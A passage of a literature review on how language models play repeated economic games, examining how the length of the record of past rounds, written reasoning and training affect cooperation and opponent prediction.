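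It would also explain why CHBench's result may not carry over to current models, most of which write out their reasoning before they answer. An adviser would add a second opinion to their own analysis. CHBench's models had no analysis beyond two hundred words of chat, and if those words were mostly friendly agreement, the models had little else to base their choices on.

Each game had one conversation, held before play, and all thirty moves followed from it. If an adviser talked a player into a bad move, the data would show thirty bad moves, and the fit would count them as thirty independent observations. The chat result therefore rests on far fewer independent observations than the number of rounds implies, and a few unlucky conversations could noticeably shift a model's estimated level.

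Processing mistakes could do the same. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) rechecked the raw responses behind its own first release and found default values recorded as choices, a wrong equilibrium, and a dramatic wording effect caused by an unflagged zero in the analysis. CHBench shows no sign of such an error. But a model told to reply with only a number is most likely to write a sentence instead when it has just read a chat, so I would check the raw replies from the chat condition first.

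## Does a longer record of past rounds make models cooperate more?

Language models usually cooperate much more when they can see even one past round than when they can see none. As the record gets longer, cooperation often falls again, sometimes almost to zero, although some models keep cooperating in some games at every length. The evidence for this fall comes mainly from *The Memory Curse*, released in May 2026. Earlier experiments gave models records too short to reveal it.

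### GPT-4 in ten-round games

GPT-4 looked unforgiving in the best-known early experiment. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues; preprint 2023, journal version 2025) had GPT-4 and four other models of the time play ten-round games and told them how long each game would last. In the prisoner's dilemma, one scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later round.

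Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and defecting against a cooperator earned 10, so GPT-4 finished with 90 points by continuing to defect, compared with the 72 it would have earned by going straight back to cooperation. But GPT-4 was not simply maximising its points, because it cooperated in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated, even though defecting in the last round would have earned it 2 more points with no risk of retaliation. Akata and colleagues also found that it did not adjust its play to the last round or to different chances of another round. In the 2023 preprint, when they told GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

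Fontana and colleagues report in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the same game.

Akata and colleagues' games show little about the effect of history length, because the record grew by one round at a time, never held more than nine rounds, and the researchers did not vary its length separately from the round number. GPT-4's play also matches GRIM, a strategy that defects permanently after one defection and needs a record of only one round.

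### What a second round changes

Pal and colleagues varied the length of the record, but only from one round to two. They again gave their five models invented past rounds, this time covering the opening rounds and every combination of outcomes in the last two rounds, for a total of 21 situations.

Claude Sonnet 4 became less forgiving when it saw two past rounds instead of one. It always cooperated when it saw only a round of mutual cooperation, but defected when it also saw that the opponent had exploited it in the round before. GPT-5 became more forgiving. When it saw only one round, it always defected if the opponent had exploited it. When it saw two, it was willing to cooperate if it had exploited the opponent first, in which case the opponent's defection may have been retaliation.

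With one round on record, all five models' strategies could sustain cooperation in an endless game, meaning that each cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. With two rounds on record, this was still true of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but not of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3.3 70B. Pal and colleagues describe Llama as very cooperative in this test, so it probably failed because other players could exploit it.

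### Cutting the record in mid-game

If a record of defections keeps a model from cooperating, shortening the record might bring cooperation back. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 workshop paper by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, tested this with two small OpenAI models and two small Google models. Each played twenty rounds against a scripted opponent that always defected. After fourteen rounds, the software either deleted the opponent's defections from the record, kept only the last three or seven rounds, or left the record unchanged as a control. In half of the games, the models never had a record.

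Across all the games, cooperation fell from 25.6% before the record was deleted to 20.1% afterwards. Monoli and colleagues conclude that the models had already settled into retaliation, and that deleting the record made the collapse worse. The control games do not support the second claim. Cooperation fell by 5.4 percentage points in those games, where nothing was deleted, compared with 4.4 to 7.0 points in the other groups.

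Most of the fall in cooperation among the models with a record comes from the opening round. All of them cooperated in that round, before the opponent had done anything, and very few did so in the second. The opening round contributes about 7 points to their average of 16.8% before the cut. Without it, they cooperated in about 10% of rounds before the cut and about 9% after, so the cut seems to have changed very little.

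The design also made cooperation unlikely to recover, because the opponent never stopped defecting. A model that saw only the last three rounds had no more reason to cooperate than one that saw the last fourteen. Some models wrote reflections on the game as they played, and these stayed in the prompt after the earlier rounds were removed. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points in games with reflections and 2.7 points in games without them.

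Before the cut, models with a record cooperated with a constant defector 16.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% for models without one. Cooperating less was better play here, because cooperating with such an opponent only loses points.

### From 0 to 80 rounds

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Memory Curse*. They used seven open-weight models with roughly 7 to 120 billion parameters. Each model played copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. The history length was 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They ran each combination of model, game and history length three times, for 756 runs in total. They told the models there was a 99% chance of another round, and instructed them to maximise their total long-run payoff and to reason in writing before each move.

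Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 model-game pairs. Liu and colleagues classify the other 10 as stable, with cooperation at 95% or more. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, for six of the pairs.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
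| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

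With no record, the models mostly defected. In the trust game, no model cooperated in more than 14.5% of its moves. Some cooperated more in other games, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated 96% of the time in the traveler's dilemma. A record of one round raised cooperation in 24 of the 28 pairs, often to 100%. This fits the theory, in which the step from no record to one round matters most.

In theory, a longer record gives players no reason to cooperate less, because a player who sees 80 rounds can still use any strategy that needs only one. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that players who react to an opponent's last few moves can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, even if the opponent uses a longer memory. Yet in the 18 pairs that Liu and colleagues call "cursed", cooperation fell by a median of 39 percentage points when the record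 grew from 2 rounds to 80.

The size of the fall varied widely. In the trust game, cooperation fell by 85 points for GPT-OSS-120B but by only 3 for Mistral-7B, so the count of 18 includes both near-total losses of cooperation and changes too small to matter much. The fall was not always steady. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round at length 10 but in only 12.6% of its moves at length 80.

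Liu and colleagues report that cooperation in these pairs most often peaked at two rounds of history. But in their full results, it peaked at one round in nine of the 18 pairs and at two rounds in four. One round is therefore also worth trying when the goal is to encourage cooperation.

Even with the longest record (length 80), models cooperated more than with no record in 23 of the 28 pairs, though sometimes only slightly. The "memory curse" therefore refers to lower cooperation with long records than with short ones, and is not a reason to withhold the record altogether.

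### Which models kept cooperating?

Of the ten stable pairs of model and game, five come from the prisoner's dilemma and only one from the trust game. An experiment limited to the prisoner's dilemma, like those of Pal and Monoli and their colleagues, would have found a fall in cooperation in two of the seven models. The result depends on both the model and the game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every record length from 1 to 80, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games.

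The incentives do not explain the pattern. Sustaining cooperation in the traveler's dilemma requires only a 0.25 chance of another round, the lowest of the four games, yet five of the seven models cooperated less in it as the record grew.

The stable pairs are also weaker evidence of resistance than they appear. In seven of the ten, the models cooperated in at least 99.8% of their moves at every record length from 1 up. Their records contained almost nothing but cooperation, so a longer record only showed them more cooperation. The ten-round games of Pal and colleagues have the same limitation, since there was hardly any defection in them. An experimenter would have to give such a model a record of defection to find out whether it would keep cooperating.

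Qwen2.5-Coder-32B provides better evidence in the trust game. It cooperated in 90.2% of its moves at length 10 and 98.3% at length 80, so it kept cooperating even though its records included some defections. This pair strictly should not be among the ten, because it misses the 95% threshold at three lengths. Llama-4-Scout-17B also counts as stable in the traveler's dilemma, although it cooperated in only 0.4% of its moves at length 1, so the classification evidently starts at length 2.

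### When the runs split

Longer records often made the outcome less predictable as well. When Llama-4-Scout-17B played the public goods game, the standard deviation across three runs was 0.2 percentage points with a record of two rounds and 24.0 points with a record of 80.

In some cases the average is not close to the result of any single run. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma at length 40 was 34.2%, with a standard deviation of 46.6. One run with nearly complete cooperation and two with almost none would produce those numbers. The same model with the same prompt can apparently settle into either pattern, and three runs are too few to show how often each occurs.

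The spread shrinks again once cooperation has collapsed in every run. For GPT-OSS-120B in the public goods game, it was 2.7 points at a history length of 2, 11.5 at 5 and 0.5 at 80. A small spread at a long history length can therefore mean that the model reliably defects.

### How many rounds did the models play?

The paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of how long its games lasted. According to its methods section, each game had a 0.99 probability of continuing after every round, up to a maximum of 500 rounds. Games would then last about 100 rounds on average, since 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Only 45% would reach round 81, the first with a record of 80 past rounds, and fewer than 1% would reach round 500.

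Elsewhere, however, Liu and colleagues describe every game as lasting 500 rounds, and they quote a model's reasoning from round 500. They also report 378,000 reasoning texts, which is the product of seven models, four games, nine record lengths, three runs and 500 rounds. It is therefore almost certain that every game ran for 500 rounds and that the 99% chance was only stated in the prompt, not applied by the software.

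The length of the game affects how large the fall in cooperation looks, because a longer game gives more weight to the rounds after cooperation breaks down. If a model cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for good, its cooperation rate is 50% in a game of 100 rounds but 10% in a game of 500.

The paper's discounted payoffs allow a rough correction. They count each round 1% less than the one before, which approximates the average payoff in games that really have a 1% chance of ending after each round. In the trust game, each player gets 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. As the record grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B's plain average fell from 9.78 to 4.75, and its discounted average fell from 9.88 to 6.00. Cooperation would probably still have declined in games that ended at random, but by less than the plain averages indicate.

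### People with short records

People show a much milder version of the same pattern. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in the same proportions as those in *The Memory Curse*. To control what the students could remember, the researchers put them in groups of eight and randomly assigned each an anonymous partner every round. The screen then showed what that pair had done in its last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings.

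Cooperation fell to about 10% without a record but ended above 50% with a record of any length. It peaked at about 60% with two meetings on record, significantly higher than with none or four.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak with two opposing effects. Most students cooperated when their partner usually had, and for two such players the researchers model the chance of cooperating as

P = (n / L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

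where L is the history length, n is the number of times the partner cooperated in it, α is about 0.097 and σ is about 0.30. The second factor describes trust building up. Even when the record shows only cooperation, a player defects with probability σ^L, which is 30% after one meeting but less than 1% after four. The first factor describes the lasting effect of defections. If the partner cooperated half the time, it is 0.87 for a record of two meetings and 0.76 for a record of four. The same share of defections therefore does more damage in a longer record.

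Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that an excessively long memory leads people to hold grudges. That claim goes beyond the result, which concerns only four meetings, and the students still cooperated more than half the time at that point. The mathematical model doesn't justify extending the result to much longer records either, because its equilibrium is stable only while αL is below 1, or up to about ten meetings. The students also changed partners every round, while the language models faced the same opponents throughout. The experiment supports the finding that cooperation rises sharply between no record and a short one, but it is a poor guide to what people would do with a record of 80 rounds.

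### Can memory improve reasoning and reduce cooperation?

CHBench reported that a record of past rounds raised every model's reasoning level, which seems to contradict *The Memory Curse*. Both results could be right, because the studies score moves differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, CHBench's method treats defection as a sign of reasoning and cooperation as random play or error. If a record leads a model to defect more often, its reasoning level rises while its cooperation rate falls.

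Other work suggests that models that reason more can cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models consistently cooperated less, and in repeated games, groups with more of them earned less.

The two studies also ended their games differently. CHBench told its models that there would be thirty rounds, so in a prisoner's dilemma constant defection is the equilibrium. *The Memory Curse* left the number of rounds open and made another round very likely, so players could sustain cooperation and lost points when it broke down. The same increase in defection could therefore improve play in CHBench and worsen it in *The Memory Curse*.

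However, this explanation is harder to support when the two papers are compared over the same change in record length. CHBench compared no record with a record of ten rounds or the whole game. In *The Memory Curse*, going from no record to ten rounds raised cooperation in 25 of the 28 pairs, including six of the seven in the prisoner's dilemma. CHBench's method would treat more cooperation in that game as a lower reasoning level, so if its models had reacted in the same way, the record should have reduced their measured reasoning there.

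Written reasoning may account for some of the difference, since CHBench did not allow it. When Liu and colleagues also left it out, five of the seven models cooperated almost always in the prisoner's dilemma, both with no record and with ten rounds. Only GPT-OSS-20B defected more with the record. These results are easier to reconcile with CHBench's, but they still don't show the extra defection that the explanation requires. The rise in CHBench's levels may have come mostly from other games. Separate results for each of its fifteen games could show whether it did.

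The announced ending probably explains little of the models' defection. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated through the announced last round, and so did GPT-4 when its opponent had always cooperated.

Differences between the two studies also cannot explain the contrasts within *The Memory Curse*. With 80 rounds on record, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma but almost never in the trust game, although both games had the same stated chance of another round and the same measure of cooperation.

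## Why does a long record make some models stop cooperating?

Long records seem to stop models from cooperating mainly because they still show old defections. The length of the prompt does little harm in itself. Liu and colleagues base this conclusion on follow-up experiments in *The Memory Curse*. In the best of these, they replaced most of the record with invented rounds. Written reasoning lowers cooperation for some models in some games but raises it in others, so the paper's claim that reasoning makes the problem worse is only partly right.

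### Replacing the past with invented rounds

An 80-round record makes the prompt longer than a two-round record does, and it can also contain many more defections. To separate these effects in the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the most recent with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with the main experiment's results for two real rounds in the first column.

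| Model | 2 rounds, all real | 80 rounds, 2 real | 80 rounds, 20 real | 80 rounds, 40 real | 80 rounds, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 24.8 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 53.8 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 87.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 28.5 | 34.8 |

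All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with a fully real record of the same length. The first two columns are even stronger evidence against length as the cause. The model saw two real rounds in both, and adding 78 invented cooperative rounds raised cooperation in every model, even though it made the prompt far longer.

That rise also shows that the invented rounds do more than remove the record of defections. They give the model 78 examples of cooperation, and a model trained to continue text may continue that pattern. Filling the same space with neutral text would show how much of the recovery comes from removing defections and how much from adding cooperation.

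The position of the real rounds may matter too. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, at least half of the record showed perfect cooperation, but Gemma cooperated hardly more than with a fully real record. The real rounds always came last, so the models may give recent rounds more weight, or 40 rounds of mostly defection may be enough to discourage cooperation wherever they appear. Moving the invented rounds to the end of the record would help distinguish these explanations.

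A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, compared two invented histories of equal length. In one, both players always made the highest claim. The other mixed rounds of highest claims with rounds of lowest claims, roughly in the proportions of the original games. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of its moves after the cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. Both Llama models almost always cooperated after either one.

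This is the clearest evidence that content matters, although GPT-OSS-20B made so few high claims in the original games that its "mixed" past must have consisted mostly of low ones. Some other results are too noisy to interpret. Gemma cooperated in 35.3% of its moves when the record was entirely real and in 82.3% when only the two oldest of the 80 rounds were invented. Inventing two old rounds is very unlikely to have caused that difference, so it probably reflects chance variation between the three runs.

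### Who defects when memories are unequal?

Liu and colleagues also had copies of the same model play each other with records of different lengths. In the trust game, one player saw 2 rounds and the other saw 80. The player with the long record cooperated less in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 32.3% of the time with the short record and 4.2% with the long one. Both players were in the same game, so the gap can't be due to worse play in the games that had long records.

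It could be partly due to their roles, however. The trust game pays its two players differently, and player 1 always had the short record. The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players face the same payoffs. There, the average payoff depends only on the cooperation rate c:

average payoff = 1 + 0.5c.

The table applies this formula to the reported cooperation rates. Each player earns 1 point if the group never contributes and 1.5 if it always does.

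| Model | All three see 2 rounds | One sees 80 | Two see 80 | All three see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.25 |

Liu and colleagues describe distrust spreading from players with long records to the rest of the group. GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit that description. Llama-4-Scout-17B does not, because its groups earned slightly more when one or two players had long records than when none did. The last figure for GPT-OSS-20B is unreliable, because its three runs varied widely and the same setup produced much less cooperation in the main experiment.

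A short record can also leave a player open to exploitation. When one copy of GPT-OSS-20B saw 2 rounds and the other two saw 80, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0%. Under the game's rules, those rates give it about 0.86 points a round and each of the others about 1.19. It would have earned at least 1 by never contributing. Liu and colleagues call its behaviour resilient, but its contributions raised its partners' earnings and it got little in return.

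### What the models write before they defect

The models' written reasoning might show why they change course. Liu and colleagues counted the words in this reasoning that matched either of two lists, a forward-looking one that includes "future", "reputation" and "forgive", and a history-following one that includes "risk", "betray" and "pattern". At a history length of 80, forward-looking words made up an average of 50.4% of all matches in the settings where cooperation stayed high, and 34.0% in those where it declined.

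A second count compared cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", with hostile or defensive ones, such as "punish" and "suspicious". The table shows how often five models used them per 1,000 words of reasoning.

| Model | Cooperative, 2 rounds | Cooperative, 80 rounds | Hostile, 2 rounds | Hostile, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.6 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 12.9 |
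| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 37.9 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 30.4 | 28.3 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.8 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

As the record lengthened, cooperative words became rarer in all five models, and hostile words became slightly rarer in four of them. The models therefore don't seem to grow more vengeful.

But these counts cannot show that a change in thinking caused the defections. A model whose record is full of defection has no reason to write about maintaining cooperation, so the record could change both what the model writes and how it plays without either affecting the other. A model may also choose a move first and then write a justification for it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative? (2026)*, which searches the private reasoning of models in a collaboration task for signs of deliberate defection, acknowledges the same possibility.

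The word lists also have problems. "Maintain cooperation" counts as forward-looking, so the measure partly reflects how cooperative the game has been. "Consistently" counts as history-following even when the history is cooperative. For example, Llama-4-Scout-17B once justified cooperating in the traveler's dilemma by noting that "both players have consistently chosen action A3", the highest claim, and that phrase lowered its forward-looking score.

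Liu and colleagues also report that some models mention defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning texts and still cooperate. They take this as a sign that these models see the bad evidence and override it. But in most of the steady settings, the record held almost no defection, so many of those mentions are probably about what would happen if someone defected.

### What happens without written reasoning?

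Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning contributes to the decline by repeating the games and telling the models to output only a move. In the original games, cooperation had fallen between lengths 2 and 80 in 18 of the 28 settings. Without reasoning, it fell less in 14 of those 18, by the same amount in one and more in three. Across all 28 settings, cooperation at length 80 averaged 60% without reasoning and 50% with it.

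The results behind that average vary widely, and the paper highlights the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation most. The largest drop was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without reasoning but in only 6.9% of its moves with reasoning. Using the same kind of reasoning, it cooperated in every round of the other three games at that length.

The likely explanation is that the model almost never saw a defection to reason about in the other three games. Betraying a cooperator is also most tempting in the trust game, where it doubles one player's payoff. It raises the payoff by half in the prisoner's dilemma and by less in the other two games. Once a reasoning model defects, the defection enters the record, and the model has to take it into account when reasoning about the next round. The invented rounds support this explanation. When 78 of the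 80 rounds showed cooperation, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 97.4% of its moves in the trust game while still reasoning in writing.

Reasoning sometimes increased cooperation. At length 80, Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game without reasoning but contributed 53.0% of the time with it. Without reasoning, its cooperation in that game did not fall as the record grew because it was already absent. At most lengths it gave nearly the same answer every time, cooperating in two of the games and defecting in the other two. A smaller decline can therefore mean that a model's choices barely depend on the record, and is not necessarily a sign of greater trust.

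In several games, cooperation by the two GPT-OSS models declined about as steeply when they were told not to explain as when they reasoned. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90.6% to 1.6% in the trust game under that instruction. OpenAI built these models to reason before they answer, so the instruction may have hidden their reasoning without stopping it. If it did stop their reasoning, a long record can end cooperation without any written reasoning.

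The results for a record of three rounds also look wrong. Gemma's contribution rate without reasoning was 79.2% at that length and 0% at every other. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds, to rates close to their rates with reasoning, so some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt. The results at length 80 don't show this pattern.

### Training a model to look ahead

If a lack of forward-looking reasoning causes the decline, training a model to think ahead should prevent it. Liu and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games. They collected reasoning texts that other models had written in the public goods game, and had Llama-3.3-70B score them for forward-looking content, logic and attention to the actual history. After further filtering, they trained Mistral-7B on the remaining 1,751 texts, adjusting a small set of added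 weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

| Game, 80 rounds shown | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |

These gains are large, and three of them are in games that the training texts did not cover. But 98% of the texts that passed the filter for forward-looking style ended in a cooperative move. Liu and colleagues did not select texts by their move, and they acknowledge that style and move are correlated. The training may therefore have taught Mistral-7B to look ahead, or just to cooperate. Training a second copy on equally cooperative texts with a different reasoning style would have helped to show which.

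The traveler's dilemma rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, that the model merely learned to answer A0. According to the game rules in the paper's appendix, A0 is the cooperative move in the other three games, including the one used for training, but it is the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. Mistral-7B learned to make the highest claim, A3, so it must have learned something more general than a label. That could still be a general preference for whatever serves the whole group best.

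The trained model also cooperated much more with short records. In the trust game, its cooperation rate at a record length of 2 rose from 37.8% to 92.1%. This looks more like a general shift towards cooperation than a specific fix for long records. The shift was not fully reliable, since at some lengths 12% to 25% of runs in the traveler's dilemma collapsed into defection.

The trained model only played copies of itself, so its long records mostly showed cooperation. One game against an opponent that always defects would show better than any result in the table whether the model looks ahead or has only learned to cooperate. A player that looks ahead should stop cooperating with such an opponent, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue and lose points.

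### Do reasoning models cooperate less in general?

Studies from 2025 found that reasoning lowers cooperation even without a long record. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of single-round public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. The study also compared four pairs of models, or of settings of the same model, in single-round games. The second in each pair reasons at length before it answers.

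| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Only the last pair compares a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, and it showed the smallest change. The models in the other pairs also differ in training. Defection is also the best response in these single-round games, so a model that defects more after thinking may just be reasoning correctly.

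The same study ran a ten-round public goods game in which reasoning did lower the players' earnings. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. The o1 groups cooperated only about 20% of the time from the start, before there was any record to react to. This differs from the decline in cooperation that Liu and colleagues observed.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven players play fifteen rounds of a public goods game in which they could pay to reward or punish each other. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. But one reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This trend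 runs against the paper's title, though it is tentative because the high setting had only one run.

Newer studies find that reasoning has little overall effect on cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking were within one percentage point of each other. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. However, the standard versions could also write some reasoning in their visible answers, so the study compares more reasoning with less, rather than with no reasoning.

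*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whether reasoning is on or off. If a model already defects without reasoning, turning reasoning on can't make it cooperate less.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of models in a twenty-round prisoner's dilemma. The newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. The older models ranged from 43% (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5). The newer models cooperated selectively, 91% of the time with a generous opponent and 18% with an exploitative one.

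De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations differ in training, size and safety tuning as well as in reasoning. They call for an experiment that varies the amount of reasoning within a single model. To test the effect of long records, that experiment would also need to vary the history length. The games in these other studies lasted at most 20 rounds, so they cannot show whether current reasoning models would stop cooperating when given a record of 80 rounds.

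## Do models use the record to predict their opponent?

Stronger language models use the record to predict their opponents, and in rock-paper-scissors they learn an opponent's habits faster than people do. They are less reliable at using that information to choose the right move. To benefit from a record, a model has to read it correctly, infer how the opponent plays, and pick a good reply. Cooperation rates can't show which step went wrong, because a misread record and a poor reply can lead to the same move.

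### Reading the record

Before a language model produces a word, it turns its prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used these hidden states to find out what three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, retain about a game. In one set of games, each round offered two moves, A and B, and the opponent chose A with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to recover facts about the game from the hidden states when the language model chose its move.

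In round 15, the probe for Llama 3.1 70B learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves much faster than those from the middle rounds. Every move of such an opponent is equally informative, so nothing in the game justifies the difference. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end and badly in between. They did not test this, and the model does not necessarily rely on the moves that are easy to recover.

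### Counting moves or tracking patterns

Rock-paper-scissors is a good test of prediction because the only way to win consistently is to find a pattern in the opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds against 15 simple programs, or bots. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's last move. The other eight looked for habits in the player's moves and countered them.

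To describe how each kind of player chose its moves, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite short programs and keeps the best ones. A program scored well if it assigned high probability to the moves the player made and its code was simple. For each kind of player, they then took the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. All of these programs keep some count of the opponent's moves, use it to forecast the next move, and favour the reply that beats the forecast.

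| Player | What its program counts | Number of counts |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often the opponent plays each sign | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | How often the opponent plays each sign | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Which sign the opponent plays after each of its signs | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | Which sign the opponent plays after each pair of its signs | 27 |

One of the easiest bots repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. After three cycles, a player that only counts moves has seen three of each and has no reason to expect any particular sign. A player that tracks which sign follows which has seen rock follow both earlier scissors, so it expects rock and plays paper.

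Tracking pairs of moves helps against an opponent that repeats rock, rock, paper, paper. This opponent follows rock with rock half the time and with paper the other half, but after two rocks in a row it always plays paper.

Wang and colleagues graph the win rates but give no percentages in the text. Random play wins a third of the rounds, and a player who knew a fixed-rule bot's rule would win about 90%. Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against these bots, though less often than a player who knew the rule. These three models reached a high win rate sooner, but people eventually reached about the same level. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the hardest fixed-rule bot. Against the next two hardest, people and GPT-OSS-120B were also close to chance, while the other three models did better.

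Both people and models won less often against the bots that adapt. Against the two hardest of these, people and GPT-OSS-120B won less than the one-third expected from random play, while the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won slightly more. None of the discovered programs accounts for an opponent that is also predicting the player's moves, so all the players count as level-1 reasoners.

GPT-OSS-120B won less often as the game went on, although its record of past play kept growing. Wang and colleagues suspect that it cannot combine the information in a long prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, the same model stopped cooperating in three of the four games when its record grew long. Poor use of long records might have contributed, but neither study tests this.

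Judging by the programs, the models seem to be deeper strategists than people, but the two groups did not play under quite the same conditions. Every prompt included a list of all the earlier rounds and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round and then had to remember it. Remembering nine or 27 counts is hard, so people might have tracked more if they had seen the full list. But people also knew that each bot's strategy was fixed, which the models' prompt did not mention.

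Besides the number of counts, the programs differ in how they learn from points. The programs for people, Gemini and GPT-5.1 all store how well each move has scored after every combination of the two players' last moves, so even the human program can gradually learn to respond to a pattern. But only the models' programs also calculate what the other two moves would have earned, which could explain some of the models' faster start. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the moves and do not claim that the programs describe what happens inside a model or a person.

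The result is still a clear improvement over earlier models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played ten-round games no better than chance, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

### What the models infer, and what they say

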